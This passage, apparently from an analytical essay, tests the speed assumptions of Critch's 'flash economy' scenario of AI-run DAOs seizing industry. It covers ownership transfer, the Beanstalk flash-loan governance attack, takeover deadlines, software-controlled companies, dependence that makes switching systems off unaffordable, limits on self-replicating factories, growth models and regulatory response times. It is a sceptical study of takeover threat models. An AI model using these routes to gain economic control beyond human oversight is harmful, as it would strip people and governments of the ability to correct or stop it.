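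## How quickly ownership and control can change hands

In the flash-economy story, machines must gain control of assets before they build anything. Whether that could happen depends on what "control" means. A factory's owner, the shareholder with the most votes, the people who run its computers and the people who work on site can be four different parties.

### Four kinds of control

| Kind | What its holder can do | How fast it can move |
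|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Ask courts and police to enforce ownership | Seconds for a blockchain token, a business day for an American share, usually weeks for a building |
| Voting control | Choose directors or approve a sale | Weeks in a friendly takeover, months or longer against a board's wishes |
| Operational control | Run the systems that set prices, place orders and make payments | Minutes to hand over a password, months or years to move a large company to new software |
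| Physical possession | Use a site and keep others out | Hours if the staff cooperate, much longer if they resist |

The same party usually holds all four, but they were split in 2025 at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. On 30 September the Dutch government took the power to block the company's decisions. Within about a week, a court in Amsterdam had suspended the chief executive and given an independent administrator the votes of nearly all the shares. But managers at Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary told their staff to ignore instructions from the Netherlands, and they kept possession of the factory there, which finished most of the company's chips. Carmakers soon ran short of chips.

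### The attack on Beanstalk

Voting control can move much faster when the votes are blockchain tokens. Beanstalk, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, issues a digital coin, the Bean, meant to be worth one dollar. People who deposited certain tokens received votes, and a large enough majority could change Beanstalk's code, including the code that held everyone's deposits. On 17 April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used it to get enough votes, took the deposits and repaid the loan, all in one blockchain transaction.

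A flash loan made this possible. Such a loan needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. If the repayment fails, the blockchain treats the loan as though it had never happened. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) warned two years before the attack that someone could use a flash loan to take over the governance of another protocol, Maker.

CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, by a blockchain security company, reconstructs the takeover:

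1. The attacker deposited some Beans, which gave the right to make proposals, and proposed a change that would send out the protocol's funds.
2. The attacker waited 24 hours. After that, an emergency rule allowed a two-thirds majority to put a proposal into effect immediately.
3. The attacker then borrowed the money, exchanged it for tokens that carried votes and deposited them, which gave the proposal more than 78% of the vote.
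4. The proposal took effect, the funds moved to the attacker, and the attacker repaid the loans.

Published figures for the Beanstalk loss range from about $76 million to $182 million because they measure different things. The attacker kept 24,830 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $76 million, and sent $250,000 to a fund for Ukraine. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), by the project's developers, Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft at about $77 million, counting only assets that Beanstalk had not issued itself. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, gives the total damage as about $182 million. Most of the difference is Beanstalk's own tokens, which nobody could have sold for their earlier value because the Bean lost 90% of its price after the attack.

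Beanstalk's 24-hour waiting period began when the attacker made the proposal and held few votes. Votes could be used as soon as they were acquired, so members had no time to respond once the borrowed votes appeared. The waiting period was also of little use for checking the proposal. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proposal referred to code that was not yet on the blockchain, so members could not read what they were about to adopt. The proposal also looked like a donation to Ukraine. The developers thought it was strange but did not recognise an attack, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*.

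Many DAOs close this gap by counting only the votes that members held before voting began, then keeping the vote open for some time. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how this helped Indexed Finance, a declining investment DAO. In November 2023, someone bought votes for ten hours and proposed to take the remaining funds. One of the founders appealed to other holders, who narrowly defeated the proposal. Less than a week later, a second buyer bought too many votes for them to defeat. Their only defence was a proposal they had made earlier, which would have locked the funds away forever. Neither side wanted that, so they negotiated, and the buyer withdrew in return for about $10,000.

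After the attack, Beanstalk's developers paused the protocol and gave control of it to nine keyholders, five of whom had to sign any change. A later proposal, *BIP-35*, counted only votes that members held when voting opened. But the attacker had already sent the ether through a service that hides where money goes. The developers contacted the FBI and, according to Morris (2022) in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*, offered a $1.8 million reward for the return of 90% of the funds. Years later, Beanstalk DAO's *Disclosures* still mentioned a fundraiser to replace the stolen funds, and warned that anyone with enough capital could buy a great deal of voting power.

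The attacker gained control of tokens but no staff, buildings or lasting organisation, and nothing in the case required AI. It was also a theft, whereas Critch's DAOs mostly acquire things through voluntary deals. The case is more relevant to the story if a DAO owns ordinary companies. Suppose a DAO holds 60% of a housebuilder. Anyone who captured the DAO's votes could choose the housebuilder's directors, although its share register would still show the same owner. Control of a slow-moving asset can therefore change quickly if a fast-moving organisation owns it. The new controller would still need the directors to accept its instructions, and a court could order them not to.

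### A property takeover under American deadlines

The DAO that buys controlling shares in property companies during months 6 to 12 would face slower rules. These are the main American ones.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Settlement of a share purchase | 1 business day |
| Public disclosure by an investor who passes 5% and seeks control | Within 5 business days; later changes within 2 |
| Tender offer, a public offer to buy shares from all holders | At least 20 business days, or 10 for some agreed cash offers |
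| First antitrust review | 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer |
| Further antitrust review | 30 days after the companies supply the information requested, or 10 for a cash tender offer |
| Review of a foreign buyer | 45 days, then up to 45 for an investigation and 15 for the president's decision |
| Notice of a shareholder vote on a merger under Delaware law | At least 20 days |

Regulators have recently shortened some of these periods. The SEC (2023) cut the disclosure deadline from ten days to five business days because it thought the public should learn sooner about attempts to gain control. The ten-day tender offer, introduced in April 2026, is available only if the target company agrees and the buyer offers a fixed cash price for all the shares, according to Debevoise's *SEC Exemptive Order Reduces Minimum Tender Offer Period* (2026). An investor who wants only a controlling stake,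 or whose offer the board opposes, still has to keep the offer open for 20 business days.

Antitrust review can run at the same time as the offer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department can end the waiting period early, let it expire or ask for more information, according to the FTC's *How Mergers are Reviewed*. Most deals proceed after this first review. A buyer with cash could therefore gain control of a listed company about three weeks after launching an offer, if the company's board had already agreed to the terms. The buyer could pursue 20 companies at once, since each deal runs on its own timetable. Even if every deal first took two months to negotiate, all 20 purchases would fit within six months.

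Critch's timetable is therefore possible under the legal deadlines, but the purchases could not stay secret. Within about a week of acquiring more than 5% of its first listed company, the DAO would have to publish who it was, where its money came from and what it planned to do. Officials would have that information months before the housing project reached full speed, though disclosure alone would not stop the purchases.

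Antitrust law might provide less protection in property than elsewhere. A purchase that leaves the buyer with holdings of $133.9 million or less never needs an antitrust filing, according to the law firm Lowenstein. Above that, purchases of some types of real property are exempt, according to the FTC. The exemption can extend to shares in a company that mainly owns such property, so the DAO might buy a large owner of flats without a waiting period. The exemption would be less likely to cover a company that builds houses.

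Boards could cause the longest delays. Many listed American property companies limit any one holder to about 9.8% of their shares, partly to protect their tax status, and only the board can waive the limit. Boards of other companies can adopt a "poison pill" within a day. If a hostile buyer passes a set percentage, the other shareholders can buy new shares at a discount, which shrinks the buyer's stake. The buyer then has to persuade shareholders to replace the directors, and may have to wait for the next annual meeting. These defences work only if the board wants to resist. In Critch's story, most people are delighted with the DAOs, and a generous cash offer would give directors another reason to agree.

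Foreign-investment review could take 105 days, but it applies only if the buyer is foreign or under foreign control. A DAO with anonymous members might struggle to show that it is neither.

### Can software own a company?

Critch's story leaves out who would sign the forms that the disclosure rules require. No American state treats software as a legal person that can own property in its own name, so Critch's DAOs need people, or a legal entity such as a company, to hold shares and land for them.

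In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that a company could be left with no people in it. A person sets up a limited liability company, a common American form of business whose owners are called "members", and becomes its only member. The founder writes an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides, and then resigns. If the agreement says that the company continues without members, the program in effect controls a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and sue.

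Many states require a company to close after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that in some of these states the operating agreement can override this rule, and that founders could also set up two companies and make each the only member of the other. Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that legislators never meant these statutes to let software operate without human owners, and that judges would be unlikely to read them that way. No court has yet ruled in favour of Bayern's argument.

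Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, called companies without human controllers "algorithmic entities" and argued in 2018 that governments would find it hard to ban them. States and countries compete for company registrations, and a company can move its registration to wherever the rules are loosest. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they could not tell which ones were controlled by software. The US government gave up one way to find out in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from having to report their owners. LoPucki expected algorithmic entities to do best in crime, where a controller that nobody can imprison has the greatest advantage.

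Several states have passed laws that recognise DAOs. Wyoming's 2021 law lets a DAO register as a limited liability company and lets its members share management with smart contracts. A 2024 Wyoming law offers a different legal form to nonprofit DAOs with at least 100 members. Both laws let a DAO hold property, but both are written for DAOs that have members. A DAO that does not register can expose its members to greater liability. In November 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit to proceed on the basis that Lido DAO was a general partnership, a form of business in which partners can be personally liable for debts.

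Other lawmakers have moved to rule out AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024. A 2025 Ohio bill proposed banning AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers. In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a machine cannot be an author under copyright law, partly because copyright belongs first to the author and a machine cannot own property. None of this clearly prevents a company from following a program's advice, because the company is the legal person and the program is only its tool.

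The legal status of memberless companies may matter less to the flash-economy story than it seems, because a human director who approves everything the software proposes can give it almost the same power under ordinary company law. A court can still question or punish the director, but the arrangement would be hard to detect from outside, since directors are allowed to take advice and to agree with it often.

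### Buying firms instead of building them

If a company or a compliant director can hold the assets, automated firms could expand by buying other firms. An AI-run haulage company that owned 1% of a country's trucks and doubled its share every year by ordering new ones would need between five and six years to reach half. If it bought existing haulage firms instead, it could reach half as fast as the deals closed, and it would also gain their depots, drivers and customers. Clarke and Martin's superintelligent systems somehow come to run large parts of industry, and purchases are one possible explanation.

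The buyer also needs less money than the assets are worth. A 51% stake gives control of a company, and if that company owns 51% of another, the buyer controls the second one with only

0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 26%

of its share capital. A third layer reduces this to about 13%. The buyer can borrow part of the price too, with the purchased company's assets as security. A DAO with large stock-market profits could therefore control a much larger share of industry than its own wealth would suggest. Lenders would have to trust it, however, and other shareholders would keep legal rights against it.

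Sellers would also respond by holding out for a higher price. Suppose a company's shares trade at $10, the DAO offers $12, and everyone expects its software to make them worth $15. A small shareholder who thinks the bid will succeed should refuse to sell and wait for the $15. If enough shareholders do this, the bid fails. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart described this problem in 1980. To overcome it, a buyer has to give sellers much of the expected gain. The price could rise further with each disclosed purchase, as owners of similar companies realised that the DAO would bid for theirs next.

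Critch's housing project would bring in no revenue because the houses are free. If the DAO bought 51% of a housebuilder and made it give houses away, the other shareholders could sue, since a controlling owner may not give away company assets at their expense. To avoid this, the DAO would have to buy everyone out or pay the company a fair price for each house, and either would cost far more than a controlling stake.

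Governments can take control of a firm without taking ownership of it. On 12 April 2025, the British Parliament took a single day to pass a law that let ministers direct British Steel's blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. Jingye, the Chinese owner, kept its shares. Governments can also freeze bank accounts, stop share transfers and void purchases. An owner that relies on registers, banks and courts is therefore exposed to the state that runs or regulates them. A DAO could keep part of its wealth in tokens that nobody can freeze, but a state could still seize physical property such as a housing estate.

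Employees are a further check, because a newly purchased company still needs people to drive its trucks and repair its machines. The Nexperia dispute showed that employees may not follow the party with the votes, though they had local managers and a government on their side. Staff are much less likely to refuse an ordinary order from the company that pays them. They would probably build a warehouse without asking what it was for, and might object only when told to fortify it. Refusal is therefore a better safeguard against openly dangerous orders than against the many harmless-looking ones that come first in the story.

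### Control without ownership

Automated systems might never need to buy anything to gain control. In the slow production web, people keep legal title, but operational control moves to software they depend on.

Rent-setting software is a mild example. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents to them. The landlords could reject any recommendation, but the department argued that the software still weakened competition between them. A single program could influence rents across a city while the landlords still owned the buildings. They had not lost control, because they could stop using the software and set rents themselves.

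Switching a system off is harder when the business cannot run without it. An owner can afford to do so if

daily loss without the system × days needed to replace it < money available to cover the loss.

Imagine a supermarket chain whose software orders all its food. Without the software, the chain would lose $3 million a day for the 60 days it would need to hire and train people to do the work, a total of $180 million. If the chain has $100 million, its board still owns the business but can't afford to switch the software off. Keeping a small team that could take over within 20 days would cut the loss to $60 million, which the chain could afford. Replacement would take longer if every chain switched off its software at once, because they would compete for the same experienced staff.

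This form of control avoids most of the obstacles to a takeover. No shareholder has to sell, no disclosure deadline begins and no court has to recognise the software as an owner. A government could seize the supermarket chain, but it would face the same 60 days without a working system. The only remaining check would be the employees' ability to do the work themselves, which would weaken as they left or forgot how.

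That loss of skill takes time, so dependence explains the slow production web better than it explains the flash economy. By day 150, Critch's DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company, but those companies managed without them five months earlier. Most would still have staff who remembered the old methods, and many could return to their old suppliers. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 showed how much such staff matter. It disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world, but technicians repaired many of the machines by hand within days. Dependence could form faster where a DAO supplied something no human firm had ever made, or where the old supplier closed within weeks of losing its customers.

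## How fast an automated industrial economy could grow

The flash-economy story needs production to expand within months, and its last stage needs growth far faster than that. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, each factory-factory takes about six hours to assemble. It then gives rise to five more a day until it has used up its resources and shuts down. If none of them shut down, one becomes six after a day and 36 after two, so the number doubles every

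24 × ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 9.3 hours.

If each one shut down after a single day, the number would still grow fivefold a day and double every 10.3 hours.

### Covering the Earth in ten days

Critch does not say how large a factory-factory is. Suppose that each covers one square kilometre and that the three DAOs start with one each. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. The factories cover 0.6% of it after a week, 20% after nine days and all of it shortly before the end of the tenth day.

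Crowding would end growth at this rate much earlier. New factories need free ground, which only the factories at the edge of a cluster have beside them. To keep up the pace on the tenth day, each cluster's edge would have to advance at an average of about 100 kilometres an hour, leaving finished factories behind it.

If crews could push the edge outward by 50 kilometres a day (an invented figure), growth would fall below sixfold on the sixth day. The area would then grow roughly with the square of time, and covering the land would take about 12 weeks even with no seas or mountains in the way. Aircraft could carry parts to distant places and start new clusters, but each cluster would also soon run out of free ground in the middle.

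### The energy to build a copy

A factory that copies itself also needs energy to make its materials. Suppose that solar panels at a sunny site supply an average of 40 watts per square metre of ground, and that a kilogram of machinery takes 20 megajoules to make, which is roughly right for steel. One square kilometre of panels could then support

40 MW × 86,400 s ÷ 20 MJ/kg ≈ 173 tonnes of machinery a day.

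That is 35 grams per square metre when spread over five new factories of the same size, less than half the weight of office paper. If a factory with its machines weighs 100 kilograms per square metre, it needs almost 580 days of the sunlight that falls on it to make the materials for one copy.

Fuel from elsewhere would speed up growth only briefly. A factory making five copies of itself a day would need about 116 gigawatts, so about 170 factories would use as much energy as all of humanity does now. The three DAOs would have more than 170 factories on the third day.

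Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, made a much more detailed calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026). It uses the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce as much energy as went into making it. An economy that runs on such a source cannot grow at a rate above one divided by this time, so its doubling time is at least 0.69 times the payback time. Today's large solar installations have a payback time of about a year, so an economy that runs on them would take at least roughly eight months to double.

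Most of the material in a solar panel is there to protect it outdoors for decades. An economy that doubled every few months could use flimsy panels that last one year. Binder sketched a system of this kind, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, and estimated a payback time of about ten days. The panels would use perovskite tandem solar cells, which nobody yet makes on a large scale.

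He then added the energy needed to build the smelters and factories that produce the panels. This energy matters more in a fast-growing economy, because most machines are new and the energy used to build them is spread over few products. Including these plants and their construction time raises the shortest doubling time to 16 days. Across four versions of the system, it stays between about ten days and a month, even with delays of up to 12 days at each step in the supply chain.

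Even ten days is 26 times as long as 9.3 hours. A solar field that robots finish at sunset also produces nothing until morning, and a winter night can last longer than the factory-factories take to double. Better engineering could shorten the payback time, but only so far, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use just twice or so the energy that thermodynamics requires. Decades of work have barely changed that ratio.

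Binder's limit of ten days to a month applies to the energy system alone and assumes plentiful robot labour. It is a poor guide to how quickly an economy could build robots, vehicles and chips. These have longer supply chains, and he thinks they may well be a tighter constraint.

### Ore, sunlight and waste heat

Miners already process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and they would have to turn to poorer deposits as industry grew. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. The extra equipment would hardly slow the whole economy, because mining is a small part of it. Oil is a bigger problem, since building four times today's stock of machines and buildings with present methods would use up most of the remaining oil.

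Solar power also needs a great deal of metal. Based on the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, the stripped-down system would need 884 million tonnes of copper, about nine-tenths of current reserves, to supply 1,000 terawatts (trillion watts). Covering all land would supply about 6,000 terawatts and require over 5 billion tonnes, more than three times identified copper resources. Engineers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, so the copper supply is not a firm limit.

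Sunlight sets a firmer one. The Energy Institute, an industry body, counted 620 exajoules of energy use worldwide in 2023, an average of nearly 20 terawatts. NASA puts the sunlight arriving at the Earth at 1,361 watts per square metre, which over a disc the width of the planet comes to about 174,000 terawatts. The Earth reflects some 30% of it and absorbs about 120,000. Growth from one level to the other takes

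log₂(120,000 / 20) ≈ 12.6 doublings.

At 9.3 hours each, 12.6 doublings would take less than five days, so the factory-factories would need as much power as all the sunlight the Earth absorbs before they had covered 1% of its land. Solar power would run out well before 12.6 doublings, because panels waste most of the light that hits them and two-thirds of sunlight falls on the sea. Covering all land with panels would allow only about eight doublings.

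Nuclear fusion would avoid the shortage of sunlight but not the heat. Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. If *P* is the extra heat in terawatts, the temperature at which the Earth radiates, now about 255 kelvin, becomes approximately

*T* = 255 × (1 + *P* / 120,000)^(1/4).

If energy use doubled nine times, with all of the energy coming from fusion, it would add about 10,000 terawatts of heat and warm the Earth by about 5°C. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers fusion that produces half as much power as the sunlight falling on the Earth, and puts the warming at tens of degrees. The formula gives 37°C for that case. Solar panels cause less warming, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.

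### What money and urgency can speed up

The first few doublings would stay far below these limits, and their speed would depend more on how long it takes to build a factory, a power station or a chip plant. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Delays also become more expensive as growth speeds up. If an economy grows at a continuous rate *g*, an investment that sits unused for a time *L* effectively costs e^(*gL*) times as much. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, which means doubling in ten months, a two-year delay multiplies the cost by five, while a three-month delay multiplies it by only 1.2.

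Denain and Rivière (2026) considered a sudden surge in demand for robots in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI. They think building a new factory with unlimited money would take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. An existing American car plant can switch to a new product in six to ten months.

Denain and Rivière also looked at production during the Second World War, when American tank output grew about 4.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every five and a half months, and fighter output grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling roughly every eight months. But part of this growth came at the expense of other goods, because car factories switched to military vehicles. The United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry to convert, and needed four years to build one despite huge government spending. Output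 of a single product can therefore double in months while the economy as a whole grows much more slowly.

A shortage of gears would limit robot production. Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Each needs precision reducers, gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and the world's whole current output would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. These estimates assume human managers and workers and mostly leave out robots that build other robots, so they are a better guide to the start of an industrial boom than to its later stages.

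The boom in AI computing shows how quickly very rich and impatient buyers can build. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days. It brought in mobile gas generators because the grid connection was too small. However, xAI started with an existing building, and other companies had already made the chips and generators.

Shortages soon appeared further back in the supply chain. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. That November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power. Early in 2026, the research firm TrendForce estimated that contract prices for ordinary memory chips were rising by more than half in a single quarter. Higher prices quickly shifted memory from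 phones and laptops to AI servers, but new plants still took years to build. Micron, which had begun building a memory plant in Idaho in 2023, expected its first output in mid-2027.

Spending more can redirect existing supplies within weeks and build ten plants at once instead of one, but it has done much less to shorten the years that each plant takes. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder and a reader disagreed about whether these construction times would hold back an automated economy. Binder argued that chips are a small part of all physical capital, and that chipmakers could offset long delays by building more capacity. The reader replied that chip production might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling, even if it did not hold up the first.

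### How fast could the whole economy double?

Binder's main result concerns all industries together. The mathematician John von Neumann showed that an economy that reinvests everything it makes has a maximum growth rate. In the simplest case, each machine makes 0.9 copies of itself a year, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. The stock then grows at a rate of 0.8 a year and doubles in a little over ten months.

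*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* does the same calculation for 398 American industries. Government input-output tables record how much each industry buys from the others, including steel, electricity and machinery. Binder replaced the workers in the tables with computers and robots. At $30 an hour, a robot that works almost without a break does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so one that costs $30,000 to make would pay for itself in six weeks.

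With factories running as hard as they would in a national emergency, the maximum growth rate is 0.79 a year, a doubling time of about ten and a half months. The doubling time is closer to two years if people consume part of the output, and just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories keep their present hours. It depends much more on the machines that make machines than on the price of robots.

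In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder also allows for cheap equipment that wears out sooner and for the fastest production methods in American records since 1947. This shortens the doubling time to four to eight months. All these figures assume an economy already devoted to machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy has far more shops, hospitals and consumer goods, and he estimates that converting it would take several years.

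He also assumes that AI and robots can already do every job, and he holds technology fixed. The first assumption makes his growth estimate higher than it would be if people still had to do some of the work, and the second probably makes it lower. The tables record real industries, so they are better evidence than a guess about future factories, but they can't show how a thousandfold larger industry would obtain permits, land or spare parts.

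*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes three stages of growth and reaches a similar figure for the second. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, and physical output could rise tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and factories double about once a year. In the third, machines that build things on a molecular scale might copy themselves in days or weeks. One reader objected that the estimate for the first stage assumes workers are fairly similar. The best workers may be many times as good as the average, the reader argued, and AI direction could then raise output much more.

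The economist Robin Hanson worked from history instead of engineering. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of steady growth: hunting, farming and industry. By his later figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, output doubled about every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth was roughly a hundred times as fast in each period as in the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about 55 days, which happens to match Critch's housing project. The 2000 paper went further and said the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time in days.

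The word "weakly" matters because there have been only two such jumps, and nobody measured output for most of those two million years. The pattern is a good reason not to treat 15 years as fixed, but it doesn't explain what would cause the next jump or how a steelworks could double in a week.

### What microbes prove

Some living things copy themselves much faster than any of these economies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, which can double in less than ten minutes. The laws of physics therefore allow self-copying in hours or minutes.

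These rates cannot last. If a bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram doubled every ten minutes, its descendants would outweigh the Earth after 22 hours, but its food runs out long before that. The bacterium also has a large advantage, because the sugars and other chemicals it takes in are already dissolved around it and have to travel only about a thousandth of a millimetre to where the cell needs them, and because each cell carries everything it needs to make another.

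A factory has to get ore from one place and fuel from another, melt metals that no microbe could melt, and assemble parts from hundreds of suppliers. An economy of algae could not replace factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* points out that algae can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances.

Microbes are better evidence for microscopic machines, the third stage in Davidson and Hadshar's scheme. Critch compares his factory-factories with "gray goo", an imagined swarm of microscopic machines that copy themselves and consume everything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that engineers might eventually beat biology, because evolution cannot build infrastructure that is a large disadvantage at first and only becomes useful later. That may be true in the long run. But a DAO that buys mines and hires construction companies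 in its first six months is using ordinary industry, and how fast bacteria multiply is almost no evidence of how soon the DAO could replace that industry with microscopic machines.

### The tasks that machines cannot do

Many economists expect growth far below any of these rates, mainly because they doubt that machines will soon do every task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the remaining tasks "weak links". In a simple version of their model, ten tasks are all necessary, and total output *Y* depends on the output *yᵢ* of each:

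1/*Y* = 1/*y*₁ + 1/*y*₂ + … + 1/*y*₁₀.

If each of the ten tasks has an output of 10, *Y* is 1. If machines make the output of nine tasks infinite, *Y* rises to 10 and stays there until somebody improves the tenth. Workers who leave the other nine tasks can raise this limit by helping with the tenth, but output still depends on what people can do.

Jones and Tonetti fitted their full model to American data since 1950. If automation continues as it has, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, growth accelerates without limit, but not until about 2060. These results are preliminary. They rest partly on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

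Past experience partly supports their argument. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) repeats Jones's example that an office computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth stayed near 2% a year. But computers left most tasks to people, so they are a poor guide to machines that could replace people in all of them. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti do not allow automation to happen early enough. Their fastest scenario has growth of 13% in 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%.

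Epoch AI's growth model shows how much the answer depends on such assumptions. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes simulations in which growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. In these simulations, growth above 30%, which economists in this debate call "explosive", requires AI to automate 50% to 70% of tasks. A more cautious version of the model gives 12% growth when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

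The default version also predicted 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. The model also assumes that AI without a body can replace all human labour, which is a serious weakness when applying it to a story about mines and factories. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which introduced the model, acknowledges that in practice AI would probably need robots and other equipment.

Investment might keep up if the robots existed. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) notes that China sustained growth of around 10% a year and that countries have occasionally managed 15%. It argues that doubling this to 30%, with AI helping to build the new capital, is not far-fetched. But even at 30% a year, an economy would take 2.6 years to double.

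Binder and the economists disagree less than their figures suggest. He writes that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation will not happen, and in Jones and Tonetti's model growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links. They mostly disagree about when, or whether, machines that can write software will also be able to do jobs like repairing a burst pipe in an old building. In Critch's story, the DAOs have robots for almost everything within a year, but he does not explain how they automated the last few tasks.

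Weak demand could also slow growth. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* asked who would want a new car every other day. Another answered that the owners of AI might keep building for an arms race or to remake the world to suit their beliefs. Without a purpose like these, owners who remained in control would have little reason to reinvest nearly everything, and growth would fall below the maximum.

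### One doubling a year

For each of these doubling times, the table shows how long it would take to go from current energy use to the output of solar panels on all land, if energy use grows in step with production. That is about 8.4 doublings from the 18 terawatts that Binder takes as current use.

| Case | Doubling time | Time for 8.4 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory-factories | 9.3 hours | 3 days |
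| Energy limit for stripped-down solar power | 16 days | 4 months |
| Full automation with cheap, short-lived equipment | 4 to 8 months | 3 to 6 years |
| Full automation with present methods | About 1 year | 8 years |
| The same, with moderate saving | About 2 years | 17 years |
| Growth of 30% a year | 2.6 years | 22 years |
| Industrial era so far | 15 years | 126 years |

A doubling time of about a year seems a reasonable fast case for an economy of robots and ordinary factories. Much of the first year of Critch's story could still happen at that speed, because bargaining software, deals with major companies and purchases of existing firms do not require more steel or cement. Builders who matched Tesla's pace in Shanghai could also finish some of the DAOs' guarded facilities within the year.

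The free houses would be harder to provide, because an economy that doubles in a year grows by only 41% in six months, while the housing project grows tenfold. Most of the extra cement, glass and labour would have to come from other building work, as tank production once took steel from car production. The DAOs could still house many people, but materials would become scarce and expensive for other customers.

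The second year would change most. Three factories of one square kilometre each, doubling every year, would take about 26 years to cover the land. The DAOs would start from a much larger base if they already controlled existing industry. Towns and industry occupy roughly 1% of the Earth's land, and growth from 1% to 100% would take less than seven years at the same rate. A planet covered in factories within a decade of full automation would still be a catastrophe, and farmland and fresh water would run short well before factories covered the land. But people would see it coming for years, as they do in the slow production web.

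If a government took three years to agree on a limit, industry would grow eightfold in the meantime. With factory-factories, the same growth would take 28 hours.

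## How quickly legislatures, regulators and courts respond

If factories and robots doubled once a year, governments would have years to stop them. The response-time test divides their task into detecting a problem, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. In past cases, this has taken from a few hours to more than ten years. Much of the difference depends on whether officials needed a new rule or already had the power to act.

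### The pacing problem

Lawyers call the gap between fast-changing technology and slow-changing law the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, gave two causes in a 2011 book on the subject: many laws assume that technology will stay roughly as it was when legislators wrote them, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update those laws have become slower.

An American law of 1986 illustrates the first cause. It let investigators obtain emails without a warrant once the emails had been on a server for more than 180 days. Storage was so expensive then that legislators assumed anyone who left a message on a server for that long had abandoned it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that investigators needed a warrant, but by then many people kept years of correspondence online. Courts can correct an outdated law without waiting for the legislature, but only after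 somebody brings a suitable case.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why acting early is also difficult. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people rely on the technology that changing it is expensive. Under the response-time test, waiting therefore makes detection easier but execution harder.

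### Ten years after the flash crash

On the evening of 6 May 2010, the exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades of the flash crash because their rules already allowed it, but the other responses took longer.

| Date | Response | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2010 | The SEC approves the first automatic pauses for single shares | 5 weeks |
| 30 September 2010 | The staffs of the CFTC and SEC complete their report | 21 weeks |
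| 8 April 2013 | Price limits for single shares begin as a trial | 2 years 11 months |
| 21 April 2015 | British police arrest Navinder Sarao | Almost 5 years |
| 11 April 2019 | The SEC makes the price limits permanent | 8 years 11 months |
| 28 January 2020 | A judge in Chicago sentences Sarao | 9 years 8 months |
| 22 June 2020 | Brokers begin to report orders to a single audit trail | 10 years 1 month |

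The SEC approved the first trading pauses 16 weeks before the report that explained the 2010 flash crash. It did not need to know the cause to decide that trading in a share should stop for a few minutes after a violent price change. The pauses began as a trial covering only companies in the S&P 500.

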